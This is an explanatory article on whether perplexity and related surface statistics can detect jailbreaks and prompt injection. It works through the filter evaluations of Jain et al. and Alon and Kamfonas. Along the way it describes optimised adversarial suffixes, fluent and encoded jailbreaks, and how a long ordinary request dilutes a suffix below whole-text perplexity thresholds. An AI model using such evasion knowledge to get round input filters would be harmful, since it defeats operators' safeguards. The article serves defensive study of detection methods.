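# Can Perplexity and Other Surface Text Statistics Show Whether an Input to a Language Model Is Harmful?

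## What do perplexity and other surface statistics measure?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained to refuse certain requests. But people have found many ways to word an input so that a model complies with a request it should refuse. An input written for this purpose is called a *jailbreak*. Developers can therefore add a filter, a program that examines each input and decides whether to pass it on to the model. Some filters are *content classifiers*, models trained to judge from an input's meaning whether it is harmful. Others rely on a *surface statistic*, a number that a program computes from the form of a text (its length, its characters, how predictable its wording is) without judging what the text asks for.

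The best-known surface statistic is *perplexity*, which measures how well a language model predicts a text. Researchers began using it against jailbreaks in 2023, when Zou and colleagues published an automated search for strings that made chatbots comply with forbidden requests. The strings looked like gibberish, and *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) found that GPT-2, a small open model, predicted them very badly. Whether such a statistic can show that an input is harmful depends first on what it is calculated from.

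### From tokens to perplexity

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. The tokenizer's output alone is enough to compute two surface statistics, the number of tokens in the text and the average number of *characters per token*, which is low for encoded or scrambled text.

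Computing perplexity requires a language model as well as the text. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example of an unfinished sentence that describes the water of Walden Pond as "so beautifully" something. The next word is more likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear" than "refrigerator". The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on.

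Such products quickly become too small for a computer to represent, so programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so it is convenient to flip the sign and use −log p, which is larger for less probable tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The value of −log p is 0.69 nats for a token with probability one half, 3.0 nats for 1 in 20, and 8.0 nats for 1 in 3,000.

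Jurafsky and Martin give a small example using a model that predicts each word from only the one before it, built from questions that people in Berkeley asked a restaurant-information system. The model gives the words of "I want English food" probabilities of 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011 and 0.5, and gives the sentence ending there a probability of 0.68. The product of these probabilities is 0.000031. Its negative natural logarithm is about 10.4 nats, and the step from "want" to "English" contributes 6.8 of them.

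Perplexity takes the average cost per token and undoes the logarithm:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | earlier tokens))

Here x is the text, n is its number of tokens and x_i is the token in position i. The restaurant question has a total negative log-probability of 10.4 nats over five steps, or 2.08 per step, which gives a perplexity of about 8. If "Chinese" replaces "English", the same textbook probabilities give a perplexity of about 5.6. Both sentences have the same grammar, but people in Berkeley asked that system for Chinese food more often.

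A text with a perplexity of 20 is as hard for the model to predict, on average, as a series of random choices among 20 equally likely tokens. Each token in such a series has probability 1/20 and therefore a loss of 3.0 nats, and the exponential of 3.0 is about 20. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, describes perplexity as the geometric mean of the number of real choices for the next token and gives three reference values: 1 if the model gave probability 1 to every token that came, infinity if it gave any of them probability 0, and the size of the vocabulary if it always spread its probability evenly over all tokens.

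Perplexity is an average over tokens, so quite different texts can have the same perplexity. A text has a perplexity of 20 if every token has probability 1 in 20, but also if half the tokens are certain and the other half each have probability 1 in 400.

### The text and the reference model

A text's perplexity depends on the *reference model*, the language model whose probabilities go into the formula. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy ran the WikiText-2 text collection through 18 models and got perplexities from 2.8 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 13.9 for a half-billion-parameter Qwen model.

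Such differences come partly from how well the models predict text and partly from their tokenizers. The same text was 288,252 tokens long with the Llama 4 tokenizer and 328,704 with the one the Mixtral models use. Splitting a text into more tokens spreads its total negative log-probability over more of them, which lowers the average even if the model predicts the text no better. When Taylor and McCoy corrected for this by using Llama 3's token count for every model, the perplexity of one Mixtral model rose from 4.10 to 4.99.

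*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) uses untrained models to show that perplexity depends on the tokenizer. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so its average loss per token is the logarithm of the vocabulary size and its perplexity is the vocabulary size itself. The untrained model with the smallest vocabulary therefore has the lowest perplexity. A common remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that this only partly solves the problem, because on English web text, untrained models with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens still score better than untrained models with larger or smaller vocabularies.

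Perplexity also depends on how much text comes before each token. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide for programmers, computes the perplexity of WikiText-2 twice with the same GPT-2 model. The result is 19.44 when the text is cut into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so that the start of each block has nothing before it. It falls to 16.44 when the blocks overlap and nearly every token has at least 512 others before it. A short prompt therefore scores higher on a perplexity filter than a long one in the same style, because a larger share of its tokens have little or nothing before them. A defender can also supply context on purpose. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026), a paper on spotting intrusions in computer logs, uses PPL(x | c) for the perplexity of a log entry x given a stretch of earlier log c. In a chatbot, c could be the conversation so far, since a one-word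 reply that looks bizarre alone may be the obvious answer to the question before it.

Jurafsky and Martin warn that a model gives an artificially high probability to sentences that were in its training set. A passage that thousands of websites have copied is therefore likely to have low perplexity, whatever it asks for.

Researchers use different reference models to compute perplexity. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), work on attacks typically uses the model under attack, while work on defences more often uses one separate model for every text. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that using the protected model itself might require no extra computation, because it already produces the necessary probabilities during normal operation.

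The choice of reference model changes which inputs a perplexity filter stops. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used the same rule to set a cut-off for each of five reference models, then ran ordinary, harmless instructions through each. With Falcon-Instruct as the reference model, 97% of the instructions passed, compared with 89% for Vicuna. A cut-off of 1,000 under GPT-2 therefore has no fixed equivalent under another model, and anyone who replaces the reference model has to set the cut-off again. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) cites this lack of comparability as one reason for computing perplexity from word-sequence counts instead.

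### Dilution, and why defenders use windows

Because perplexity averages over a whole text, a long ordinary passage can hide a short strange one. Suppose a request of 180 tokens in normal English, averaging 3.0 nats per token, is followed by 20 tokens of near-gibberish, averaging 8.0 nats. The request contributes 540 nats and the ending 160, for a total of 700 nats over 200 tokens, or 3.5 per token. If the same ending follows a request of only 20 tokens, also averaging 3.0 nats, the total is 220 nats over 40 tokens, or 5.5 per token.

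| Text | Tokens | Average nats per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long request alone | 180 | 3.0 | about 20 |
| Strange ending alone | 20 | 8.0 | about 2,981 |
| Long request with the ending | 200 | 3.5 | about 33 |
| Short request with the ending | 40 | 5.5 | about 245 |

The last two rows have the same ending, with the same surprisal, but the longer ordinary text before it in the last row lowers the perplexity from 245 to 33, which is unremarkable for English prose. With these figures, a filter that flags any whole text above 1,000 would catch the ending only if the request before it had five tokens or fewer. The 8.0 nats are an illustration, and real strings can score higher. In Alon and Kamfonas's data, nearly nine in ten of the machine-made attack prompts exceeded 1,000 over their full length.

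*Windowed perplexity* avoids averaging over the whole text. The filter computes each token's negative log-probability, divides the text into short windows of a fixed number of tokens, and calculates the perplexity of each window separately. Jain and colleagues used 10-token windows and treated a text as suspicious if any window's perplexity exceeded the cut-off. In the example, a window within the gibberish has a perplexity of about 2,981 whether the request before it has 20 tokens or 180. A window with five tokens of request and five of gibberish has a perplexity of only about 245, but the placement of the windows matters little because a 20-token ending always contains at least one complete 10-token window.

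Scoring a text in windows produces more false alarms than scoring it once as a whole, because each window is another chance for a harmless text to exceed the cut-off. A text of 200 tokens contains twenty windows. If each harmless window had a 0.5% chance of exceeding the cut-off, independently of the others, the filter would flag nearly 10% of harmless texts of that length. A web address or a misspelt name in an email can be enough to fill a window with improbable tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, therefore hold that an isolated spike in windowed perplexity does not by itself identify an attack. They look instead for a rise that persists from token to token.

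### The kinds of harmful input

An input is *harmful* if it asks for harmful output or tries to make a model act against its rules. This definition covers several kinds of text that share few surface features.

A *plain harmful request* openly asks for something dangerous or forbidden in ordinary words. An *optimised suffix* is a usually unreadable string, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to the end of such a request to make the model comply. The suffixes Jain and colleagues tested were 20 tokens long, like the ending in the example above.

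A *fluent jailbreak* has the same aim but is written in readable prose, for instance with the request wrapped in a story or a role-play. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, call such a prompt "semantic" if its perplexity is in the range of ordinary text and removing any one compact run of tokens would not stop the jailbreak from working. By this definition, a perplexity filter has nothing to detect. Some prompts in their collection spread the request over several turns of conversation, each of which may be harmless when read alone.

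*Encoded text* puts the request into a cipher or a format such as Base64, which represents data as letters and digits. *Prompt injection* plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from the task its user gave it. The user may be innocent and never see the planted text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards body NIST, lists direct and indirect prompt injection separately from misuse, according to the OECD's summary. Instructions planted in an email or a web page are indirect prompt injection.

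These kinds overlap. Google's team ran its perplexity filter on retrieved emails because an email can carry an optimised suffix. Automated search can also produce suffixes that look fluent, such as those Alshaalan and Rodrigues study. Perplexity reflects only how a text reads, not how it was produced.

### How researchers score a filter

A filter turns perplexity into a yes-or-no decision with a *threshold*, the value above which it flags an input. Some papers set the threshold on perplexity and others on its logarithm. The decisions are the same either way, because a perplexity above 1,000 is equivalent to a log perplexity above about 6.9 nats.

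To see how a filter performs, researchers run it on inputs whose true nature they know. Suppose a test uses 100 harmful inputs and 1,000 harmless ones, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless inputs (1,000) | 50 | 950 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful inputs that the filter flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither figure means much without the other. For example, a filter that flags everything has 100% recall but also a 100% false positive rate. Some papers instead report the share of harmless inputs that pass, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.

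The share of inputs that are harmful also differs between the test and actual use. If one input in a thousand is harmful, then 100,000 inputs contain 100 harmful ones, and the same filter flags 80 of them along with 4,995 harmless ones. *Precision*, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, falls from 62% in the test to under 2%, although recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

Alon and Kamfonas summarise their results with the F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight, on the view that missing an attack is worse than blocking an innocent user. The F2 score for the test above is 75%. Because it depends on precision, it also changes with the proportion of inputs that are harmful.

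*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output. It depends on the model behind the filter as much as on the filter. In the table, 20 of the 100 harmful inputs got past the filter. If the model refuses 15 of those, the attack success rate is 5%, even though the filter missed 20% of the harmful inputs. The rate can differ greatly between models. Jain and colleagues report that suffixes from one attack method succeeded in 96% of attempts on the model Guanaco and in 4% on ChatGLM.

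### Odd, an attack, or harmful

All of these scores depend on what counts as a correct alarm. A filter might be meant to detect odd text, attacks, or harmful text, and results for one of these can easily be mistaken for results for another.

Much unusual text is harmless. The Gemini report lists code, web addresses and mathematics as content that naturally has high perplexity. A plain harmful request is the central case of a harmful input, but its text is not unusual. It also isn't an attack in any useful sense, because it doesn't try to get around any safeguards.

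A prompt can also be worded as an attack without making a harmful request, or make a harmful request in ordinary wording. *WildGuard* (2024), which built a moderation tool and the data to train it, labels prompts as "vanilla" or "adversarial" by their wording and separately as harmful or benign by their request. It made part of its data by applying the same jailbreaking tactics to both harmful and benign requests. To measure false alarms, *Bergeron* (2023) used 96 prompts that applied the techniques of its attack prompts to mundane topics, so a technique used to ask for help planning a violent revolution could also be used to ask for help planning a birthday party.

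Real users also write this way without malice. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) includes benign examples in which one user opens with a notorious jailbreak persona and then asks for help adding up figures, and another tells the bot to ignore earlier prompts and asks whether a taxi fare to work can be claimed as an expense. Whether a filter is wrong to block these prompts depends on what it is meant to detect. Alon and Kamfonas state that they label prompts by intention, as attack or regular, and count an attack as an attack even if it would have failed.

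Perplexity directly measures only how unusual a text is to the model. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) shows how little it depends on meaning, using three short film reviews scored with GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, and "This film is bad" has a perplexity of 237. Misspelling the first as "This film is goodd" raises its perplexity to 1,045. Reversing the verdict therefore less than doubled the perplexity, while adding one letter without changing the verdict multiplied it by more than seven. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would reject the misspelt review but pass the long request with twenty tokens of gibberish at its end, which has a perplexity of 33.

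To infer that an odd text is harmful or part of an attack, a defender has to assume something about how such texts are produced. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* assumes that an intrusion leaves log entries that differ from normal ones in vocabulary, syntax and order, so a model trained on normal logs will probably give them low probabilities. That is reasonable for machine logs, which follow fixed formats, but people typing to a chatbot don't have to follow one.

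## Why should an improbable text be a harmful one?

Suppose that one in 10,000 harmless chatbot inputs contains a line of Latin. A filter could flag Latin because it is rare, but whether that helps detect harm depends on how often harmful inputs contain Latin. If one in 10,000 of them does too, Latin is no evidence of harm. If one in 100 does, finding Latin multiplies the odds of harm by 100. A perplexity filter has the same weakness, because it measures how unusual a text is among ordinary texts but not how common such texts are among harmful ones.

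### The likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* compares the two probabilities:

LR(x) = p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)

The likelihood ratio of a text x is p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless), where p(x | harmful) is the probability that a randomly picked harmful input is x, and p(x | harmless) is the same probability for a harmless input. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a filter that flags every text whose ratio exceeds some threshold has the highest recall possible at its false positive rate. Multiplying a text's ratio by the odds that a random input is harmful gives the odds that the text is harmful. If one input in a thousand is harmful, a text needs a ratio of about 1,000 to be as likely harmful as harmless.

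Perplexity enters the formula through its definition, by which a text of n tokens has a log probability of −n log PPL(x). Given one language model that predicts harmless inputs perfectly and another that predicts harmful inputs perfectly, the ratio for texts of the same length is

log LR(x) = n (log PPL_harmless(x) − log PPL_harmful(x))

A perplexity filter calculates only PPL_harmless. Some invented figures for four texts of 100 tokens show what it misses:

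| Text | PPL_harmless | PPL_harmful | log LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable harmless request | 20 | 30 | −41 |
| Readable harmful request | 20 | 12 | +51 |
| Harmless program code | 1,500 | 4,000 | −98 |
| Gibberish from an attack | 1,500 | 200 | +201 |

The two readable requests have the same PPL_harmless, so a perplexity filter has to pass both or flag both. The same goes for the code and the gibberish. The likelihood ratio separates each pair easily.

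The reference model isn't a perfect model of harmless inputs. GPT-2, which Alon and Kamfonas used, was trained mainly on web pages that people had selected for quality. These pages are not representative of what users type into a chatbot, and a well-written page can still explain something dangerous.

### When perplexity would be enough

A threshold on perplexity alone would work as well as one on the likelihood ratio if PPL_harmful were the same for every text. That would be the case if harmful inputs were random strings. Suppose that a harmful input of n tokens is equally likely to be any string of n tokens from a vocabulary V. There are |V|^n such strings, so each has probability |V|^−n, and PPL_harmful is always |V|, the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The formula becomes

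log LR(x) = n (log PPL(x) − log |V|)

For a fixed n, this rises with PPL(x), so a perplexity threshold flags the same texts as a likelihood-ratio threshold, and no filter can do better.

More generally, flagging low-probability inputs amounts to using a likelihood ratio and assuming that anomalies are uniformly distributed. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) discuss this interpretation in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* and credit it to Bishop.

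The assumption that harmful inputs are uniformly distributed over token strings is mostly wrong. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish, so under this assumption almost no harmful requests would be in English. For a plain request of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 20, the formula gives a log likelihood ratio of 20 × (3.0 − 10.8) = −156, which would be overwhelming evidence that the request is harmless, whatever it asks for.

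Optimised suffixes fit the assumption better. Suppose that an attacker adds k random tokens to a readable request, and that the request itself is equally probable among harmful and harmless inputs. The request's probability then cancels out of the ratio, which leaves

log LR = k (log PPL_suffix − log |V|)

where PPL_suffix is the perplexity of the suffix given the request. This is an argument for windowed perplexity, because all the evidence is in the suffix. It may also help to explain why a whole-text threshold worked fairly well for Alon and Kamfonas. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If a 20-token request has a perplexity of 20 and the 20-token suffix after it has a perplexity of 50,000, the whole text has a perplexity of 1,000. The threshold that gave Alon and Kamfonas their highest F2 score was 997. The close match is partly luck, since the best threshold also depends on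 the harmless prompts in the data.

Real inputs vary in length, so the factor n matters. Suppose a filter should flag texts with a likelihood ratio above 1,000. Rearranging the uniform formula gives log PPL(x) > log |V| + 6.9/n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the perplexity threshold is about 54,000 for a text of 100 tokens and about 200,000 for a text of 5. The threshold is higher for a short text because one or two odd tokens can raise the average over so few.

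Some of Alon and Kamfonas's harmless prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Many of the harmless prompts with huge perplexities were very short. The attack prompts were longer because each consisted of a complete request and a suffix, so length was also evidence of an attack. When Alon and Kamfonas gave a small classifier both the perplexity and the number of tokens, their F2 score rose from 87.2% to 94.2%.

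### Is low probability at least a sign of strangeness?

Research on *anomaly detection*, the search for data unlike a given collection, has found that low probability is an unreliable way to identify strange data. This is a problem even for a defender who uses perplexity only to find strange inputs and leaves someone else to judge whether they are harmful.

The best-known failure comes from image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on one collection of images and then measured the likelihood it assigned to images from another. Glow can calculate this likelihood exactly. The paper reports it in bits per dimension, an average over all the numbers that make up the image. As with the average negative log-probability of a text, a lower value means a more probable image.

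| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | New images from the same collection | 3.464 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | New images from the same collection | 2.958 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.833 |

In both cases the model gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than the familiar ones. A colour image in these collections consists of 3,072 values, so the gap between animals and house numbers is about 3,300 bits per image. A filter that rejected improbable images would have rejected pictures of dogs and trucks before pictures of house numbers.

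The whole distribution of house numbers had shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few extreme images could not account for the result. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same fault in two kinds of model besides Glow, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts a text. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give images of animals and vehicles the higher likelihood. Their analysis of a simplified Glow attributes the gap to the average and the variance of the images in each collection and to the shape of the model's density. Roughly, images that vary little can all lie near the density's peak, even if none of them resembles a training image.

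Le Lan and Dinh argue that the problem would remain even if the models of 2018 had estimated the probabilities perfectly. For continuous quantities such as brightness, a model gives a *density*, which is probability per unit of volume, and the size of that unit depends on how we describe the data. Take squares whose sides are equally likely to have any length between 0 and 2. Every square has the same density when described by its side, but when described by its area, a square with a side of 0.1 has twenty times the density of a square with a side of 2. Switching from side to area loses no information, yet it makes small squares "normal" and large ones "anomalous".

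Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any continuous distribution that meets some mild conditions, one reversible re-description of the data makes all densities equal, and another gives each point practically any density one likes. With two or more dimensions, a re-description can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because re-describing the data multiplies both densities in the ratio by the same factor, which cancels.

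They also give an example using coloured pixels. Most of the pixels are close to black, a few are white, and even fewer are one particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as the odd ones. A density filter using the exact distribution would flag only the grey ones, because the near-black pixels are spread over so many shades that each shade has no higher density than white.

Text is made of separate tokens, so a reversible re-encoding does not change the probability of a particular string. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their proof does not apply directly to text. But they expect a similar problem, because someone has to decide which texts count as the same, and choices such as the tokenizer or the language affect the result. Suppose that one chatbot input in a hundred asks for a birthday message, but people word the request in so many ways that each exact wording might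 appear once in ten million inputs. A legal notice that people paste in unchanged might appear once in a million. The notice is then ten times as probable as any one wording of the birthday request, although birthday requests are far more common overall.

Le Lan and Dinh discuss concurrent work that attributes the results of Nalisnick and colleagues to poor density estimates rather than to density itself. That conclusion requires the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images not to overlap, so that a perfect model would give the unfamiliar ones zero probability. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical, since even slight random noise in the images would make the two distributions overlap. They do agree with the concurrent work that a detector needs some assumption about the anomalies. That work shows that no test can beat chance against anomalies whose distribution is unspecified.

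### Changes of style and changes of meaning

How a text is unusual matters a great deal. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish changes in background features, such as genre and style, from changes in semantic features, the parts of a text that determine its correct label. In a film review, the word "movie" is a background feature and "beautifully" is a semantic one. Moving from film reviews to book reviews changes the background, since a book review can express the same verdict in much the same words of praise.

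They assembled 14 pairs of English datasets, each with one familiar collection and one unfamiliar one. For the perplexity test, they trained a small GPT-2 further on the familiar collection and used its perplexity to measure how strange a text was. They compared this with the confidence of a classifier trained to label the familiar texts, which they expected to be lower on unfamiliar ones. AUROC, the score for both methods, is the percentage chance that a random unfamiliar text ranks as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100.

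| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Main change | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Style | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| Long film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Style | 77.9 | 67.1 |
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | Meaning | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Wikipedia texts in four categories | Wikipedia texts in ten others | Meaning | 75.4 | 88.8 |

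Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 changes of style and worse on both changes of meaning. It would be a poor filter for the news articles, because a threshold that caught 95% of those on unfamiliar topics would also have flagged 88.5% of those on familiar topics.

A separate test came closer to changing only the meaning. It used film reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the verdict. Perplexity scored 53.5, barely better than chance, and the classifier scored only 63.7.

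None of these texts was harmful, but the same distinction applies to harmful inputs. An optimised suffix drastically changes an input's style, while a plain harmful request may differ from a harmless one only in content. If anything, the experiment favoured perplexity, because Arora, Huang and He had trained the reference model on the texts to which it was supposed to assign low perplexity, whereas a chatbot filter usually has to use a general model of web text.

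They also tried the total log-probability of a text in place of perplexity. When the familiar collection was long film reviews and the unfamiliar one was reviews of one or two sentences, the AUROC fell to nearly zero. A long text has a low total probability just because it has many tokens, so almost every long, familiar review ranked as stranger than the short, unfamiliar ones. The uniform formula avoids this by subtracting log |V| for every token.

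### Predictable text that nobody would write

High perplexity is weak evidence of harm, and low perplexity is also weak evidence that a text is normal, because the most probable text is not a normal one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a trick. Normal sequences have about 600 heads. The perplexity per toss is 1.67 for the all-heads sequence and 1.96 for a normal one, so a filter that flags only high values would pass the all-heads sequence.

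Language models show the same effect with repeated phrases. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had a large version of GPT-2 continue the openings of web documents in several ways, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. They measured perplexity with the same model. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38. When GPT-2 always chose the most probable next token, its text had a perplexity of 1.50, and 73.66% of the passages ended with a phrase repeating at least three times in a row, compared with 0.28% of the human passages.

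In such loops, each repetition made the next more probable for the vast majority of phrases that Holtzman and colleagues tried, including randomly chosen ones. People rarely write like this. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious, so their text keeps moving from predictable words to less predictable and more informative ones. If they are right, human writing will not be the most probable text even under a better language model.

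In experiments by Arora, Huang and He, repetition made the perplexity test rank texts in the wrong order. One dataset consisted of familiar sentence pairs with the phrase "and true is true" added five times. The AUROC was 19.6, so the padded texts usually had lower perplexity than the originals. Another dataset paired each sentence with a near-copy that had one word replaced by its opposite. The AUROC there was 4.5, close to a complete reversal of the correct ranking.

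Alon and Kamfonas found a similar case among their attack prompts. Their search program started from a row of twenty exclamation marks, and some of the prompts it produced still ended in that row. These prompts all had perplexities below 18, while every prompt with a real attack suffix had a perplexity above 200. In their tests, the exclamation marks did not make a model comply. A perplexity filter meant to stop working attacks should therefore pass these prompts, even though twenty exclamation marks in a row are not normal English.

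A natural fix is to flag texts with unusually low perplexity as well as those with unusually high perplexity. Researchers call this a *typicality* test, and it would catch both the 1,000 heads and the repeated phrases. It would miss a harmful request in ordinary prose, because the perplexity of such a request is typical. Much of the repetition it caught would also be harmless, such as song lyrics or a pasted table.

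### From unusual text to harmful text

Computer security researchers faced this problem before chatbots existed. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why so many anomaly detectors for computer networks had been published while so few networks used them. One reason they gave was what they call the semantic gap. A detector can flag traffic that differs from what it has processed before, but the network's operators still have to work out whether it is an attack. Network traffic is so varied that unusual activity is often innocent. They also argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things that don't belong, and anomaly detection usually relies on the latter.

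Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, relied on the stronger one. They wanted to remove adult and harmful pages from OSCAR, a large collection of web text for training language models. Earlier projects had trained a small language model on clean text such as Wikipedia and discarded pages with high perplexity. Jansen and colleagues instead trained their model on 23,702 pages that OSCAR already labelled as adult content, so a *low* perplexity meant that a page resembled harmful text. In terms of the likelihood ratio, they measured PPL_harmful but not PPL_harmless.

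On the test set, flagging every page with a perplexity below 13.51 gave an F1 score of 99%, averaged over harmful and harmless pages. Unlike F2, F1 weights precision and recall equally. The results depended heavily on the training data. In a pilot with 2,634 pages, the best threshold was 2,906 and the score on validation data was 78.4%.

The 99% is doubtful for two reasons. First, the harmful test pages came from OSCAR, but the harmless ones came from other sources, including Wikipedia, video subtitles and emails from the company Enron. A filter could do well just by telling the style of web pages from that of emails and encyclopedia articles. Second, the perplexities are suspiciously low. Even with a threshold of 4.22 the score was 94%, so most of the harmful test pages were below that value. A simple model based on counts of word sequences is unlikely to predict new text that well, so many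 of those pages were probably near-copies of pages in the training data.

A trial on raw web text supports these doubts. Jansen and colleagues ran the filter on two OSCAR files of about 119,000 pages each. It flagged all 28 pages already labelled harmful in the file that had supplied training pages, but 4 of 31 in the other file. In that second file, it also flagged 1,225 pages that had no such label. Jansen and colleagues count these as newly discovered harmful text, but the existing labels can't be used to check whether they are right.

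Classifiers did no better on new kinds of text. Jansen and colleagues trained one on tweets. It scored 91% on other tweets but labelled 78.7% of a sample of web pages as harmful. The perplexity filter labelled about 1% of the pages as harmful, which they considered far more realistic.

Without PPL_harmless, text that is easy to predict under any model, such as a cookie notice or a repeated phrase, may have low perplexity under the harmful model without being harmful. Dividing the text's probability under the harmful model by its probability under a model of harmless text would correct for this, but would not catch the 27 labelled pages that the filter missed. Jansen and colleagues suspect that the filter missed them because its training sample came only from the first 900 files of the English collection and may have lacked the kinds of harmful content found in later files.

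## How well does perplexity catch machine-generated gibberish?

Perplexity would be the ideal statistic for detecting random strings, and the unreadable suffixes that automated search produced in 2023 are the harmful inputs most like them. Two papers from that year tested whether perplexity could detect these suffixes, and they remain the strongest evidence for the method.

### A threshold set by plain harmful requests

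Jain and colleagues took requests from AdvBench, a collection of short harmful instructions, and appended 20-token suffixes generated with Zou and colleagues' search method. They tested the filter with five chat models of six or seven billion parameters: Vicuna, Falcon-Instruct, Guanaco, ChatGLM and MPT-Chat. Each model served as its own reference model.

The filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix. A second version of the filter scored the text in 10-token windows, and its threshold was the highest perplexity of any window in those requests. Setting the thresholds this way requires no examples of attacks, so the good results can't come from fitting the filter to the suffixes in the test.

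The whole-text filter let through 1% of the suffixed prompts with ChatGLM and none with the other four models. The windowed filter caught them all. Without a filter, the suffixes usually worked on Vicuna (79% of attempts), Falcon-Instruct (70%) and Guanaco (96%). Filtering also flagged some harmless instructions, about 6% on average for the whole-text version.

A maximum depends on a single text, so one oddly worded request in AdvBench could have raised the threshold considerably. The suffixed prompts still exceeded it, which suggests they were far outside the range of ordinary prose. The windows made almost no difference in this test because AdvBench requests are short and contain little ordinary prose to dilute the suffix.

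The rule also lets through every plain harmful request in AdvBench, because its threshold is the highest perplexity among them. Recall was 99% to 100% for requests with a suffix and zero for the same requests without one. AdvBench in effect served as a sample of ordinary English, and harmless instructions written in the same style would probably have produced a similar threshold.

Catching the suffixes helps a defender less when the model often complies with the plain requests, which an attacker can still send. Vicuna complied with 5% of plain requests and Guanaco with 31%. A filter that stops every suffix would therefore reduce the attack success rate from 79% to about 5% on Vicuna, but only from 96% to about 31% on Guanaco. Alpaca, which Jain and colleagues used to test a different defence, complied with 95% of plain requests and 96% of suffixed ones, so even perfect detection of suffixes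 would have protected it very little.

Jain and colleagues were surprised that such a simple filter worked, because many detectors proposed for manipulated images had been broken. They attribute the difference to the weakness of the search methods available for text and warn that these methods might improve. The suffixes in the main test were not designed to evade a perplexity filter.

### Adding length to perplexity

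Alon and Kamfonas tested the idea against a much larger and more varied collection of harmless prompts. They picked 67 harmful requests at random and generated 1,407 prompts from them by running the published search program on Vicuna for 50 hours on a single graphics processor. They compared these with about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Two thirds of those came from Tapir, a collection of written instructions. The rest included reading-comprehension passages, reasoning problems, requests about Python code and 6,994 messages people had sent to GPT-4.

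The reference model, GPT-2, was not used to create the suffixes, but it gave nearly 90% of the generated prompts a perplexity above 1,000. Five chat models also gave such suffixes high perplexity in the other study, so the suffixes seem improbable under language models in general.

Alon and Kamfonas compared filters by their F2 score, which for precision P and recall R is

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The weighting is easier to see in terms of counts. If a filter catches C attacks, misses M and raises A false alarms, the same formula becomes

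F2 = 5C / (5C + 4M + A)

A missed attack therefore lowers the score as much as four false alarms. The scores on the test set, with human-written jailbreaks excluded, were:

| Filter | F2 |
|---|---|
| Flag perplexity above 400 | 87.0% |
| Flag perplexity above 1,000 | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 99.1% |

The exclusion matters, because the classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set.

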